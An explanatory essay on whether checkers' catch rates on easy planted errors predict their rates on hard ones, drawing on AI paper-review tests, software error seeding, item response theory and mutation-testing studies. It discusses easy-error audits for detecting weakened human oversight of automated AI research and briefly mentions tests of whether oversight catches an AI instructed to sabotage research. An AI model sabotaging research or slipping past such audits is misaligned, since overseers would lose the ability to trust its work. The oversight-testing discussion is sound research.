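# Do catch rates on easy planted errors predict catch rates on hard ones?

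## What would it mean for easy catches to predict hard ones?

Planting errors is a way to test how well a checker finds errors. The checker can be a person, a test suite, a tool or an AI model. The tester deliberately puts errors into a program, a manuscript or a set of results, gives it to the checker, and counts how many of these planted errors the checker reports. Software engineers test their test suites this way, security researchers test tools that scan code for vulnerabilities, and several groups have recently tested AI models that review research papers. A natural error is one that arose in ordinary work.

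Researchers plant errors because the number of natural errors in a paper is unknown. Suppose a reviewer reports five problems in a paper, and the editor finds that four are real and one is a false alarm. The editor still can't calculate the catch rate, the share of the paper's errors that the reviewer reported, without knowing how many errors the paper contains. The reviewer caught all of them if there are four, but only half if there are eight. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an attempt to measure how common mistakes are in published AI papers, using a checker built on GPT-5 and human validation of the results. Such validation can show how many of the checker's reports are right, but not how many mistakes it missed.

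The editor plants ten errors in a copy of the paper, and the reviewer reports seven of them, a catch rate of 70%. The editor can use that rate to estimate how many natural errors the reviewer missed only if the natural errors were as easy to find as the planted ones. If they were, the four natural errors the reviewer found were 70% of the total, so the paper held about six (4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 5.7) and two remain. If the reviewer catches only half of the natural errors, four remain. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools, and considered this kind of correction, in which a 10% catch rate for some type of error means assuming there are ten times as many as the systems find. Litvak concludes that it probably won't work yet, because it fails for any type of error that no system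 catches.

A catch rate also depends on the checker's threshold, which is how likely an error must seem before the checker reports it. A reviewer who lists every odd-looking sentence may catch nine of ten planted errors but also raise thirty false alarms. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, while the weakest caught 30 and made 125. Systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments, although the best model, run without its reasoning mode, made 704 and caught 66. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell how much of the difference in catches came from skill and how much from a lower threshold.

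Some tests include control items with no planted errors. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports on 65 defects planted in scientific code and 69 control changes. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. They also raised objections to some of the controls, and most of those objections were about real weaknesses, so an apparent false alarm can be a natural error the tester missed. The count of planted errors can also be wrong. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment proposals, each pairing a published paper's design with a copy that had a flaw edited in. Graduate-level validators checked a sample, and the team then estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid.

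### Four meanings of "predict"

Testers mostly plant easy errors, because they take little effort to make. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models reached the top score immediately, and it took several more rounds, with passages deleted as well as altered, to produce errors on which the models' scores differed. Easy errors are those that most checkers of a given kind catch, and hard errors are those that most of them miss, however the planter labeled them.

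Someone who says that easy catches predict hard ones may mean any of four things:

- Level prediction: one can calculate the hard catch rate from the easy one.
- Rank prediction: checkers who do better on easy errors also do better on hard ones.
- Tracking over time: when one checker's easy catch rate falls, its hard catch rate falls too.
- Floor inference: a checker that misses easy errors will also miss hard ones.

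These don't always go together. The table gives invented catch rates for three reviewers in two situations. Each cell shows the easy rate, then the hard rate, in per cent.

| Reviewer | Situation 1, March | Situation 1, September | Situation 2, March | Situation 2, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 / 40 | 84 / 28 | 96 / 40 | 86 / 50 |
| B | 90 / 55 | 78 / 41 | 90 / 35 | 80 / 44 |
| C | 60 / 12 | 45 / 6 | 60 / 12 | 50 / 20 |

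In situation 1 the reviewers have less time in September than in March. Tracking over time holds, because every reviewer gets worse on both kinds of error. Rank prediction fails, because A catches more easy errors than B but fewer hard ones. Level prediction also fails. An editor who learned from A in March that the hard rate is 56 points below the easy one would expect B to catch 34% of hard errors, but B catches 55%.

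In situation 2, the editor has told the reviewers to leave slips to the copy-editor and focus on the methods. Rank prediction now holds in both months, because A catches more than B, and B more than C, on both easy and hard errors. Tracking fails for all three reviewers because their easy rates fall while their hard rates rise.

The floor inference holds in both situations, since C misses a large share of the easy errors and most of the hard ones. It would fail for a reviewer who never looks at the tables but knows the relevant theorems by heart.

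Which claim matters depends on the use. An editor choosing between reviewers needs rank prediction. Anyone estimating how many errors are left in a paper needs level prediction, the most demanding of the four. An early warning only has to show that checking has got worse. That requires tracking over time, or at least the floor inference, which gives a signal only once the easy catch rate is already poor. A fall in the hard catch rate is reason enough to investigate, whether it is from 40% to 28% or from 20% to 10%.

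Tracking as defined, however, requires only that the hard rate fall when the easy rate falls. Suppose that all three reviewers keep their easy rates from March to September while their hard rates halve. Tracking has not failed, because no easy rate has fallen, but nobody has been warned. For a steady easy rate to be reassuring, the reverse must also hold, so that the easy rate falls whenever the hard rate does. A ceiling effect, the loss of information when nearly every checker scores close to 100%, makes a missed warning more likely. A checker that stops 64 easy defects out of 65 could lose much of its skill at difficult work before its easy rate dropped noticeably. How closely the two rates should move together is a question for statistical models of skill and difficulty.

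### What makes an error hard

Some errors are hard to notice because the discrepancy is small. One defect planted in the astrophysics code shifted the edges of the data bins by half a bin, which puts many measurements in the wrong bin, but the output looks normal. But the checks in that project caught nearly all the defects, so a defect that a tired human reader might well miss can be easy for another kind of checker to catch.

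Catching other errors takes outside knowledge. In about 8% of the flawed proposals that Ebadian and colleagues made, the experiment relies on a theorem, a bound or some other formal condition, and the edit breaks a requirement for using it. The text may still read smoothly, with no sign of the error for a reader who does not know the requirement.

Omissions are harder still to notice. From one paper Litvak deleted the disclosures about pre-registration (the practice of publishing a study plan before collecting data) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors picked the results that suited them. None of the systems flagged the missing disclosures. Seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions.

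Other errors can be found only by comparing several parts of a paper. For example, a methods section might give 212 participants, while the groups in a table eleven pages later add up to 198 and a note in the appendix accounts for six of the missing people. Each passage looks fine by itself, but together they leave eight participants unaccounted for. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), a test of error detection in research papers, reports large differences in what models detect and says such errors are hard to find in long texts.

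Finally, flawed reasoning can look plausible. One of the tampered proposals left failed cases out of its win-rate calculation. A model wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag" when the sound design came first, but praised it as a solution when the sound design came second. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often chose a flawed design because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. The edits were also small, with a median of about 20 words in a text of about 1,050. These flaws were therefore hard in at least two ways, and the benchmark's makers had removed items that a panel of models had already solved. Even so, the strongest models picked the sound design in both orders in 78 to 79% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

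So errors can't all be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Litvak found that the commercial tool Refine.ink was among the best on statistical errors and internal consistency but among the weakest on causal inference and incomplete reporting. Such a tool could score well on an easy-error test made up of wrong numbers, and the test would not reveal its trouble with missing information.

### Two contrasts that studies often mix

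Whether an error is easy or hard to catch is a separate question from whether it is planted or natural. For example, a misspelt name in a published paper is a natural error but an easy one, while the flaws in *Tampered ML* are planted and hard. When a study finds that a checker scores lower on errors from real work than on simple planted errors, the gap may come from difficulty, artificiality or both, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

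Planting can make an error easier to catch than its natural counterpart, for instance if the edit leaves a change of style that gives it away. Ebadian and colleagues screened their pairs for unnatural prose and similar cues for this reason. Natural errors are also biased as test material. As an example of a benchmark with real errors, Ebadian and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 collection by Son and colleagues drawn from papers with published corrections or retractions. It can include only errors that somebody had already found, and the ones nobody has found may well be the hardest.

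Some test items fall between the two. The testers based eleven of the defects they planted in the astrophysics test on objections that the project's co-lead had raised during real analyses.

The mix of errors matters too, even if every planted error perfectly resembles a natural one. A checker might catch 90% of numerical slips and 20% of omissions. If the tester plants equal numbers of each, the checker catches 55% overall. If four out of five natural errors are omissions and the rest are numerical slips, it catches 34% of them (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20). Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over categories and names this as the test's most important limitation, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers.

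### The proposal

AI systems now write much of the code in AI research and run a growing share of the experiments, while people appear to be checking the work less closely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) note that it is unclear how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, 2026) expect undetected errors particularly in automated safety research.

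An easy-error audit is a proposed way to detect when checking has weakened. At regular intervals, an organisation plants easy errors in the work under review, without telling the checkers which items contain them, and records the share caught. If checkers who used to catch 95% now catch 80%, the organisation infers that checking has weakened and that more hard errors are getting through, and it investigates before relying on further results.

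The AI safety researcher Ariel Gil drew up an agenda, now paused, for testing how oversight fails when AI systems automate AI safety research. Gil proposed giving safety researchers faulty research outputs in a blinded test. The proposal relied on the floor inference, that people who miss fairly simple flaws should not be expected to find complex ones easily. This inference needs only a single experiment and does not depend on easy and hard catch rates tracking each other over time. Gil has since come to think that the specific experiment mostly does not work as first designed.

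Other proposals come close. Chan and colleagues want companies to measure how often their oversight systems catch an AI that has been instructed to sabotage research. This test uses planted misconduct, but it is run in a sandbox rather than in daily work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as an early warning, in which auditors question researchers about work they have approved, without planting any errors. They would also track indirect signs of attention, such as review rates, but they warn that stable figures are not evidence of good understanding. The same doubt applies to an easy catch rate that holds steady at 95%. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, include a planted error among their tests of whether a decision-maker understands a safety case, the structured argument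 that a system is safe to deploy. Nobody has taken these tests yet.

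## Under what conditions should an easy catch rate carry information about a hard one?

Programmers have used planted errors to estimate the number of natural ones since the early 1970s. *Software Quality* traces the usual calculation to a 1972 technical report by Harlan Mills of IBM.

### Mills's estimate

Suppose a tester plants S errors in a program, and a test team finds s of them along with n natural errors. Like the editor who divided four natural errors by a catch rate of 70%, Mills divides n by the catch rate for planted errors, s/S:

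estimated natural total = n × S / s

Suppose 100 errors are planted in a program, and a team finds 90 of them along with 45 natural errors. If the team is assumed to catch natural errors at the same rate, the estimate is 45 × 100 / 90 = 50 natural errors, of which 5 are left. But if the team catches only 30% of natural errors, the program had 150 and 105 are left. The estimated total is then too low by a factor of 3, and the estimated number left by a factor of 21. The number left matters more to anyone deciding whether to release the program. The team can't detect the mistake from its counts, which are 90 and 45 in both cases.

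When the tester plants few errors, chance can also distort the estimate. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, gives the example of a program with 80 natural errors and 20 planted ones. A programmer finds 25 errors, 6 of them planted, which gives an estimate of 63 natural errors (19 × 20 / 6). The estimate would have been exactly 80 if 5 of the 25 had been planted, and 105 if 4 had been.

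According to the same report, errors may not all be equally easy to find. There was little hard data in 1977, but the general impression was that any programmer would find some errors quickly, while other errors were consistently hard to find. Gerald Weinberg had raised a similar doubt in 1970, when he suggested planting bugs to train and evaluate programmers. He took the idea from radar stations, where artificial aircraft kept the operators alert, but he conceded that real bugs are harder to imitate than real aircraft.

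Mills's estimate can be accurate even when errors differ in difficulty, as long as the planted errors have the same mix of easy and hard as the natural ones. Take a program with 100 natural errors, half of them easy (the team catches 90%) and half hard (it catches 30%). The team finds 60 of them. If the tester plants 100 errors with the same mix, the team finds about 60 of those too, and the estimate is about 100. Of the 40 natural errors left, 35 are hard. If all the planted errors are easy, the team finds about 90 of them and the estimate drops to about 67.

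The Air Force report also describes a variant without planted errors, in which two programmers search the same program separately and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate the total. In the example above, each would find 60 errors, and the lists would share about 45 because both programmers find mostly easy ones. The estimate would be 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, which is 20 too low. The report warns of this bias and also of the opposite one, where the programmers use different techniques, so their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

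Planting easy errors would do no harm if the tester knew how much easier they were to find. According to Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, estimates work satisfactorily when planted and natural faults cause failures at rates that have a known, constant ratio. In the example with 105 errors left, testing would have to reveal the planted errors about 6.5 times as fast as the natural ones. A tester who knew that ratio could calculate the 30% catch rate from the 90% one. But measuring the ratio requires a program whose natural errors are already known.

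Lloyd and colleagues also suggest sorting faults into more uniform groups, and the Air Force report includes models that do this. The tester then estimates the hard natural errors from hard planted ones. This is sound, but it requires someone to make hard errors, which an easy-error audit avoids. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling" but describes the estimates as preferable to a guess.

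### An experiment on equal difficulty

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumptions. They took 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions of them, each with a single planted error. They measured difficulty by mean time to failure, which is how long a program runs, on average, before it goes wrong. The longer an error takes to cause a failure, the harder it is for testing to catch.

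Their summary of the experiment, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, gives a mixed verdict on three assumptions:

- Planted and natural errors are about equally hard to find. The results supported this, since both kinds included errors of every degree of difficulty.
- All errors of one kind are equally hard. This was false for planted and natural errors alike.
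- Errors do not interfere with one another. This was false too, because a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

The first result means that simple methods of planting errors can produce hard errors as well as easy ones. It supports Mills's estimate less than it seems to, because the estimate depends on average catch rates, and two sets of errors can both range from trivial to nearly undetectable and still have very different averages. Another limitation is that the check consisted of running the program, which requires no understanding of the code. A person reading the same 408 versions might have found quite different errors hard.

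The second result matters more for the easy-error audit. If errors made by the same method differ widely in difficulty, a tester can't assume that a new batch is as easy as the last one. A fall in the catch rate from 95% to 88% might then be due to a harder batch rather than a worse checker. A tester can guard against this by trying each batch on other checkers first, or by reusing errors whose difficulty is known, provided the checkers don't remember them.

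### A model with one skill

People who design exams face a similar problem, since they have to compare candidates who answered questions of unequal difficulty. Item response theory, which Georg Rasch, Frederic Lord and others developed in the 1950s and 1960s, puts the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty on the same scale. Applied to checkers and errors, its formula for the probability of a catch is:

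P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If ability equals difficulty, the checker catches the error half the time. The slope a sets how sharply the chance of a catch rises with ability.

The table shows what happens when a checker loses one unit of ability, with a = 1. The loss might come from fatigue, haste or a worse tool.

| | Easy errors, before | Easy errors, after | Hard errors, before | Hard errors, after |
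|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker checker | 95% | 87.5% | 30% | 13.6% |
| Stronger checker | 99% | 97.3% | 69% | 45% |

Both checkers face the same errors, and the stronger one has about 1.65 units more ability. When each loses one unit, the weaker checker's easy rate falls by 7.5 points, which a regular audit could plausibly notice. The stronger checker's easy rate falls by less than 2 points, while its hard rate falls by 24. On 100 easy planted errors, the stronger checker would miss about three instead of one, a difference that chance alone could produce. This ceiling effect is most harmful with good checkers, because their hard rates can fall the most. The astrophysics checks stopped 64 of 65 defects. If those defects had all been equally difficult, a one-unit loss would have cut the expected number only to about 62.

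Under this model, all four meanings of "predict" hold. A checker with more ability does better on every error, so checkers rank in the same order on easy and hard errors. A change in one checker's ability moves both rates in the same direction, and a checker that misses easy errors misses more of the hard ones. If only one skill were involved, reviewer A in situation 1 of the previous section could not have beaten B on easy errors and lost on hard ones.

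A tester can predict a hard catch rate from an easy one using odds, the chance of a catch divided by the chance of a miss. A 95% catch rate, for example, gives odds of 19 to 1. For the errors in the table, every checker's hard odds are its easy odds divided by about 44. A tester who has measured both rates for one checker can therefore calculate another checker's hard rate from its easy rate. An easy rate of 90% implies a hard rate of 17%, 95% implies 30%, and 99% implies 69%. The calculation is least dependable when the easy rate is near 100%, where an error of four percentage points in that rate can change the predicted hard rate by almost forty.

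### What breaks the link

Catching hard errors may require a second skill. A reviewer can catch a wrong total in a table by reading closely, but to notice that an experiment breaks a theorem's requirement, the reviewer must also know the requirement. A reviewer who reads 95% of passages closely and knows the relevant requirement in 80% of cases would catch 95% of the wrong totals and, if the two are independent, 76% of the broken requirements. An equally careful generalist who knows the requirement in only 40% of cases would still catch 95% of the wrong totals but only 38% of the broken requirements, and an audit using only easy errors would not reveal the difference.

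The audit would work better if the first reviewer stayed but got tired. If the reviewer read only half the passages closely, the easy rate would fall to 50% and the hard rate to 40%. So an audit with easy errors can reveal a loss of attention but not a loss of expertise. The floor inference holds if catching a hard error takes everything that catching an easy one does and more, because the hard rate then can't be higher than the easy rate. It fails when a checker has another way to find the hard errors, such as a program that tests a theorem's conditions without reading the text.

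Even with a single skill, errors can differ in slope. People miss some easy errors mainly through bad luck, such as an interruption, so skill makes little difference to whether they catch them. These errors might have a slope of 0.3, while the hard ones have a slope of 1.5. A one-unit loss of ability then lowers the easy rate from 95% to 93.4% and the hard rate from 30% to 8.7%. Both rates still fall, so rank prediction and tracking hold in principle. But the ratio between the odds is no longer fixed, so a tester who relied on the figure of 44 would miscalculate the hard rate.

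The hard catch rate must also be high enough to fall when a checker gets weaker. Every system that Litvak tested missed the same seven omissions, so a weaker system could not have caught fewer of them. In tests where checkers choose between given answers, guessing sets the minimum score. Models that guessed on the tampered proposals would have scored 25%, so a model already near that score could not do much worse.

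The threshold can move too. If the weaker checker in the table loses one unit of ability and lowers its threshold by one unit, the two changes cancel out. It still catches 95% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, so an audit that records only catches would show no change. But the lower threshold also makes the checker object to more sound passages. If it used to object to 5% of them, it now objects to 12.5%. In a paper with 200 sound passages, false alarms rise from 10 to 25. Someone has to sort through them, and may start dismissing correct reports along with the false ones.

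Differences in threshold can also make easy and hard catch rates correlate across checkers. In a large group of reviewers with equal ability but different thresholds, those who caught more easy errors would also tend to catch more hard ones. A study can rule this out only if it counts false alarms. If a checker's threshold rises for slips but falls for flaws in the method, as it might after the editor's instruction in situation 2, the two catch rates move in opposite directions.

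### Noise can hide a link

Many studies measure easy and hard catch rates for a group of checkers and report the correlation, r, between the two rates. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the rates rise together along a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. A low correlation can mean that the rates are unrelated or that the study measured them badly.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain how this happens in psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word is the name of a different colour. In a large project involving many laboratories, every attempt to reproduce the effect succeeded. Yet the task is not very good for telling people apart, because nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount. Small measurement errors are therefore enough to change people's ranking from one session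 to the next.

The relevant quantity is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Hedge and colleagues point out that reliability falls when people differ less, even if each measurement is as precise as before. When almost every checker catches the planted errors, catch rates differ little between checkers, so their reliability is low. Such catch rates can confirm that checking takes place, but they are a poor measure of who does it better.

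Suppose a study gives each reviewer 50 easy errors and 10 hard ones. The reviewers' long-run catch rates on easy errors average about 97%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.6 points. Because each reviewer sees only 50 easy errors, chance adds scatter with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Reliability is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in observed rates that comes from real differences between reviewers, so for the easy rate it is 1.6² / (1.6² + 2.4²), or about 0.3. Long-run rates on hard errors average about 50% and vary much more, with a standard deviation of 16 points. But each reviewer sees only 10 hard errors, so chance adds about the same amount of scatter, and the reliability of the hard rate is about 0.5.

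Noise of this kind shrinks the correlation by a known amount:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the easy rate × reliability of the hard rate)

If the true correlation is 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31, which readers may well mistake for a weak link. The number of reviewers adds further uncertainty. With 20 reviewers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.15 to 0.66.

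Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* does this for the Stroop task and a similar one, to test whether people who are slowed more by distraction also make more mistakes because of it. The reliabilities were between 0.46 and 0.66, and the correction raised correlations of about 0.3 to about 0.5, so noise explained only part of the weak relationship. The correction needs care because it magnifies estimation errors along with the correlation. In the reviewer study, it would turn an observed correlation of 0.45 into 1.16, which is impossible.

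Low reliability is still a problem in comparisons between groups, such as trainees and experienced reviewers. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* criticises earlier papers for suggesting otherwise.

### Shared causes can create one

A high correlation can also mislead. In an invented study, three reviewers have two hours each to check a paper. They catch 68%, 70% and 72% of the easy errors, and 20%, 23% and 20% of the hard ones. Three others have eight hours each, and they catch 88%, 90% and 92% of the easy errors and 45%, 48% and 45% of the hard ones. The correlation between the two rates is zero within each group but 0.98 across all six reviewers, because those with more time catch more errors of both kinds.

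Time is a confounder here because it affects both rates, making them rise together. The size of the checker can be another, since a larger software test suite tends to catch more errors of every kind. This matters a great deal in mutation testing. Paper length can also be a confounder when reviewers check different papers. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* discusses the general pattern, in which subgroups lead to a different conclusion from the full data.

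Whether a confounder makes the correlation useless depends on how somebody wants to use it. An editor choosing among reviewers who all have two hours learns nothing from the correlation of 0.98. But if less time lowers both catch rates, an organisation worried that its reviewers are spending less time on each paper can treat a falling easy rate as a useful sign of that problem. A study that adjusts for effort could therefore find no link between easy and hard rates without weakening the case for an audit meant to detect a loss of effort.

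### Between checkers and within one checker

An audit follows the same checkers over time, while most studies compare different checkers once. The correlation within one checker over time can have the opposite sign from the correlation across checkers. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* illustrates this with Hamaker's typing example. Good typists are both faster and more accurate than bad ones, so speed and accuracy are positively correlated across people. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes.

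*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* attributes such differences mainly to two kinds of performance drawing on the same limited resource. For a reviewer, that resource might be time. Reviewers with more time check both the tables and the proofs more thoroughly, so the two catch rates are positively correlated across reviewers. But a reviewer who has only four hours and moves one of them from the proofs to the tables will catch more wrong totals and fewer broken arguments. An audit could even cause this shift if the reviewer suspects that someone is planting errors in the tables, and the easy catch rate would then rise as the hard one fell.

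The opposite mistake is just as possible. A study of reviewers A and B in situation 1, done only in March, would have found that the better reviewer on easy errors was the worse one on hard errors. Concluding that an audit could not work would have been wrong, because both reviewers' catch rates on easy and hard errors had fallen by September. A lack of correlation between checkers is evidence against using easy catch rates to predict how checkers rank on hard errors, but whether a checker's two rates change together over time has to be tested separately.

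That evidence has to come from repeated measurements. *Repeated Measures Correlation* presents a method that compares each person's results with that person's own average, which removes lasting differences between people. In one of its examples, 11 people each completed four blocks of 288 visual searches, and the within-person correlation between reaction time and accuracy was −0.41 (95% interval −0.66 to −0.07). Even with more than 12,000 searches, the strength of the relationship remained quite uncertain. A study of whether a checker's easy and hard catch rates move together would need several rounds of both kinds of error for each checker, and ideally something that weakens the checking, such as a heavier workload.

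For AI checkers, it is not always obvious what counts as the same checker. The same model given longer papers, or less computing time per paper, is one checker under new conditions. A new version of the model may have a different balance of skills, so comparing it with the old version is more like comparing two reviewers. An organisation that changes models should measure the catch rate on hard errors again before relying on the catch rate on easy ones.

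### A checklist for reading the studies

These are the points to look for when a study reports that easy catches do or don't predict hard ones:

- The same checkers looked for both easy and hard errors, and the study sorted the errors by catch rate, not by the planter's label.
- The easy rate was far enough below 100% to reveal a loss of ability, and the hard rate was far enough above zero, or above guessing, to fall.
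- The hard errors called on the same skill as the easy ones, or any extra knowledge they needed stayed constant.
- The study counted false alarms, so that readers can tell a change of skill from a change of threshold.
- Each checker saw enough errors of both kinds for the rates to be reliable, especially if the reported correlation is low.
- Time, effort and size were similar for all checkers, especially if the reported correlation is high. If the purpose is to detect a loss of effort, effort should vary.
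- For level prediction, the study tried out its calculation on checkers or errors that it had not used to work out the relationship.
- For tracking over time, it measured the same checkers repeatedly while the quality of their checking changed.

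## Do tests that catch small artificial code changes also catch real bugs?

Programmers check a program with a test suite, a collection of tests that each run part of the program and compare the output with the right answer. Mutation testing measures how good a suite is by planting errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, and changes one small thing in each, such as a plus sign to a minus sign. It then runs the suite on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test, so it is the suite's catch rate on planted errors, many of which are easy to catch.

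Two of the difficulties in the previous section matter less for test suites. A computer can run thousands of suites on thousands of mutants, so data on planted errors are plentiful, although real bugs are still scarce. The suite must also pass on the original program first, so a test that fails on a mutant has detected the change, not raised a false alarm, and there is no threshold that could shift.

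### A small example

A shop charges 5 for delivery, but orders of 50 or more go free. All amounts are whole numbers. The program is:

```
def fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The table shows five mutants and the fee that each one gives for three orders.

| Mutant | Change | Order of 80 (should be 0) | Order of 20 (should be 5) | Order of 50 (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
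| A | `>=` becomes `>` | 0 | 5 | 5, caught |
| B | `>=` becomes `<` | 5, caught | 0, caught | 5, caught |
| C | `50` becomes `51` | 0 | 5 | 5, caught |
| D | `return 5` becomes `return 0` | 0 | 0, caught | 0 |
| E | the tool deletes the `if` and its `return 0` | 5, caught | 5 | 5, caught |

A suite that tests only the orders of 80 and 20 catches B, D and E, so its mutation score is 60%. A and C survive because no test checks an order of exactly 50. Adding that test raises the score to 100%.

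The program can still be wrong. Suppose the shop had decided that gift cards don't count towards the 50, and the programmer forgot to exclude them. All three tests pass, and none of the mutants resembles the mistake, because the tool can only alter existing code.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. In a program that returns the larger of two numbers, changing `>` to `>=` makes no difference, since either number is the right answer when they are equal. No procedure can identify all such equivalent mutants, and many studies drop every mutant that none of their tests catch.

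### The coupling effect

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, which a few small changes would fix. The coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch complex ones. Their tests on Fortran programs caught all of more than 22,000 mutants that combined several changes. Offutt (1992), in *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect*, ran further experiments with combinations of simple faults, and all the results supported the coupling effect.

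This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a complex error in this sense isn't necessarily hard to catch. A combined mutant contains simple errors that the tests already catch individually, so it escapes only if the changes cancel each other out. In the delivery program, for example, reversing the comparison and swapping the two fees gives the right answers again. But an extra change usually adds another way for a test to fail, so combined mutants tend to be easier to catch than single ones.

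The gift card mistake, by contrast, contains none of the simple errors. Real bugs often affect several lines and need complex changes to fix, while most mutants differ from the original in one line (Gay and Salahirad, 2023, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*). The early experiments show that catching easy planted errors predicts catching complicated planted ones. To find out whether it also predicts catching natural errors, researchers had to collect real bugs.

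### Are mutants easier to catch than real bugs?

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared real bugs, errors planted by hand, and mutants, which are versions of a program with small artificial code changes. The real bugs all came from Space, a C program of about 5,900 lines that the European Space Agency developed, and the 38 bugs were found during testing and use. Other researchers had planted the errors by hand in seven C programs of 137 to 513 lines. For each program, Andrews and his colleagues made mutants, drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each, and recorded what share of the mutants and of the other errors each suite caught.

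In Space, the median suite caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real bugs. In the seven small programs, the suites caught more of the mutants than of the hand-planted errors, by 22 percentage points on average and 34 at most.

The hand-planted errors were hard because researchers had filtered them. Ten people tried to write realistic errors, and the researchers then threw out the 38% that at least 350 of their tests caught and another 18% that were too hard. Andrews and colleagues suggest filtering mutants the same way when an experiment needs hard errors.

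The result for Space supports level prediction, but only for the average suite in one program. Individual suites caught between 65% and 82% of the mutants and between 53% and 97% of the real bugs. The range for bugs is wider partly because there were only 38 of them. The equal averages also don't show whether rank prediction holds, since the suites that caught the most mutants may not have caught the most bugs.

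The agreement disappeared when Namin and Kakarla (2011), in *The use of mutation in testing experiments and its sensitivity to external threats*, used the same C programs and tests with a different tool, which has 108 kinds of change. Their mutants tended to be harder to catch than the real bugs. In a set of Java programs, their mutants were also harder to catch than hand-planted errors, the reverse of the result in C. (The Java test suites may have been poor, as the highest mutation score was below 30% in three of the programs.) A mutation score of 75% therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed catch rate for real bugs, and converting one into the other requires measuring the relationship for the particular tool and kind of program.

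### What 357 real bugs showed

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) later ran a much larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines, for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They kept the 357 of 1,179 candidates for which a test could expose the bug and they could separate the fix from unrelated changes. Like other collections of natural errors, this one leaves out bugs that nobody had found. It also leaves out bugs that no automated test could trigger.

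When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test that exposes it or strengthen an old one. Just and colleagues formed 480 pairs of test suites that differ only in that test, so only the second suite catches the bug. They then made about 230,000 mutants, which are versions of the code with a small artificial change. In 75% of the pairs, the second suite also caught more mutants. For 73% of the real bugs, a test that exposed the bug also caught at least one mutant that the first suite had missed.

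Part of this comes from code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. In 222 pairs, the new test ran statements that no earlier test had run. The mutation score rose in 94% of these pairs, and the new test caught 28 extra mutants on average. In the other 258 pairs, coverage stayed the same, the score rose in only 59%, and the new test caught about two extra mutants.

This difference affects the floor inference. If no test runs a line, the suite can't catch a mutant or a real bug there, so mutants that survive for this reason are solid evidence of a blind spot. When tests do run the line, mutants are a less reliable guide to whether the tests examine the result closely enough.

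Read in reverse, each pair can also show what happens when a suite loses a test that caught a real bug. In a quarter of the pairs, the mutation score would not change. Where coverage stays the same, the suite would typically miss only a couple more mutants, out of what may be hundreds or thousands. A steady score over time is therefore weak reassurance that a suite still catches the same real bugs, even though test suites involve no randomness and the score can register a change of a single mutant.

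### The bugs without a matching mutant

For 95 of the 357 bugs, none of the tests that exposed the bug caught an extra mutant. Just and colleagues examined each of these bugs and concluded that better rules for making mutants would have covered 32 of them. Some of these rules are simple, such as swapping two arguments of the same type.

For the other 63 bugs, 17% of the total, they found no suitable rule. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Seven were code that should not have been there. In five, the programmer had called the wrong one of two similar methods, for example one that returns a percentage instead of a cumulative percentage. Others depended on the surrounding code, the rules of a library or the limits of computer arithmetic. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which fails when the product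 is too large for the computer to store and comes out as zero.

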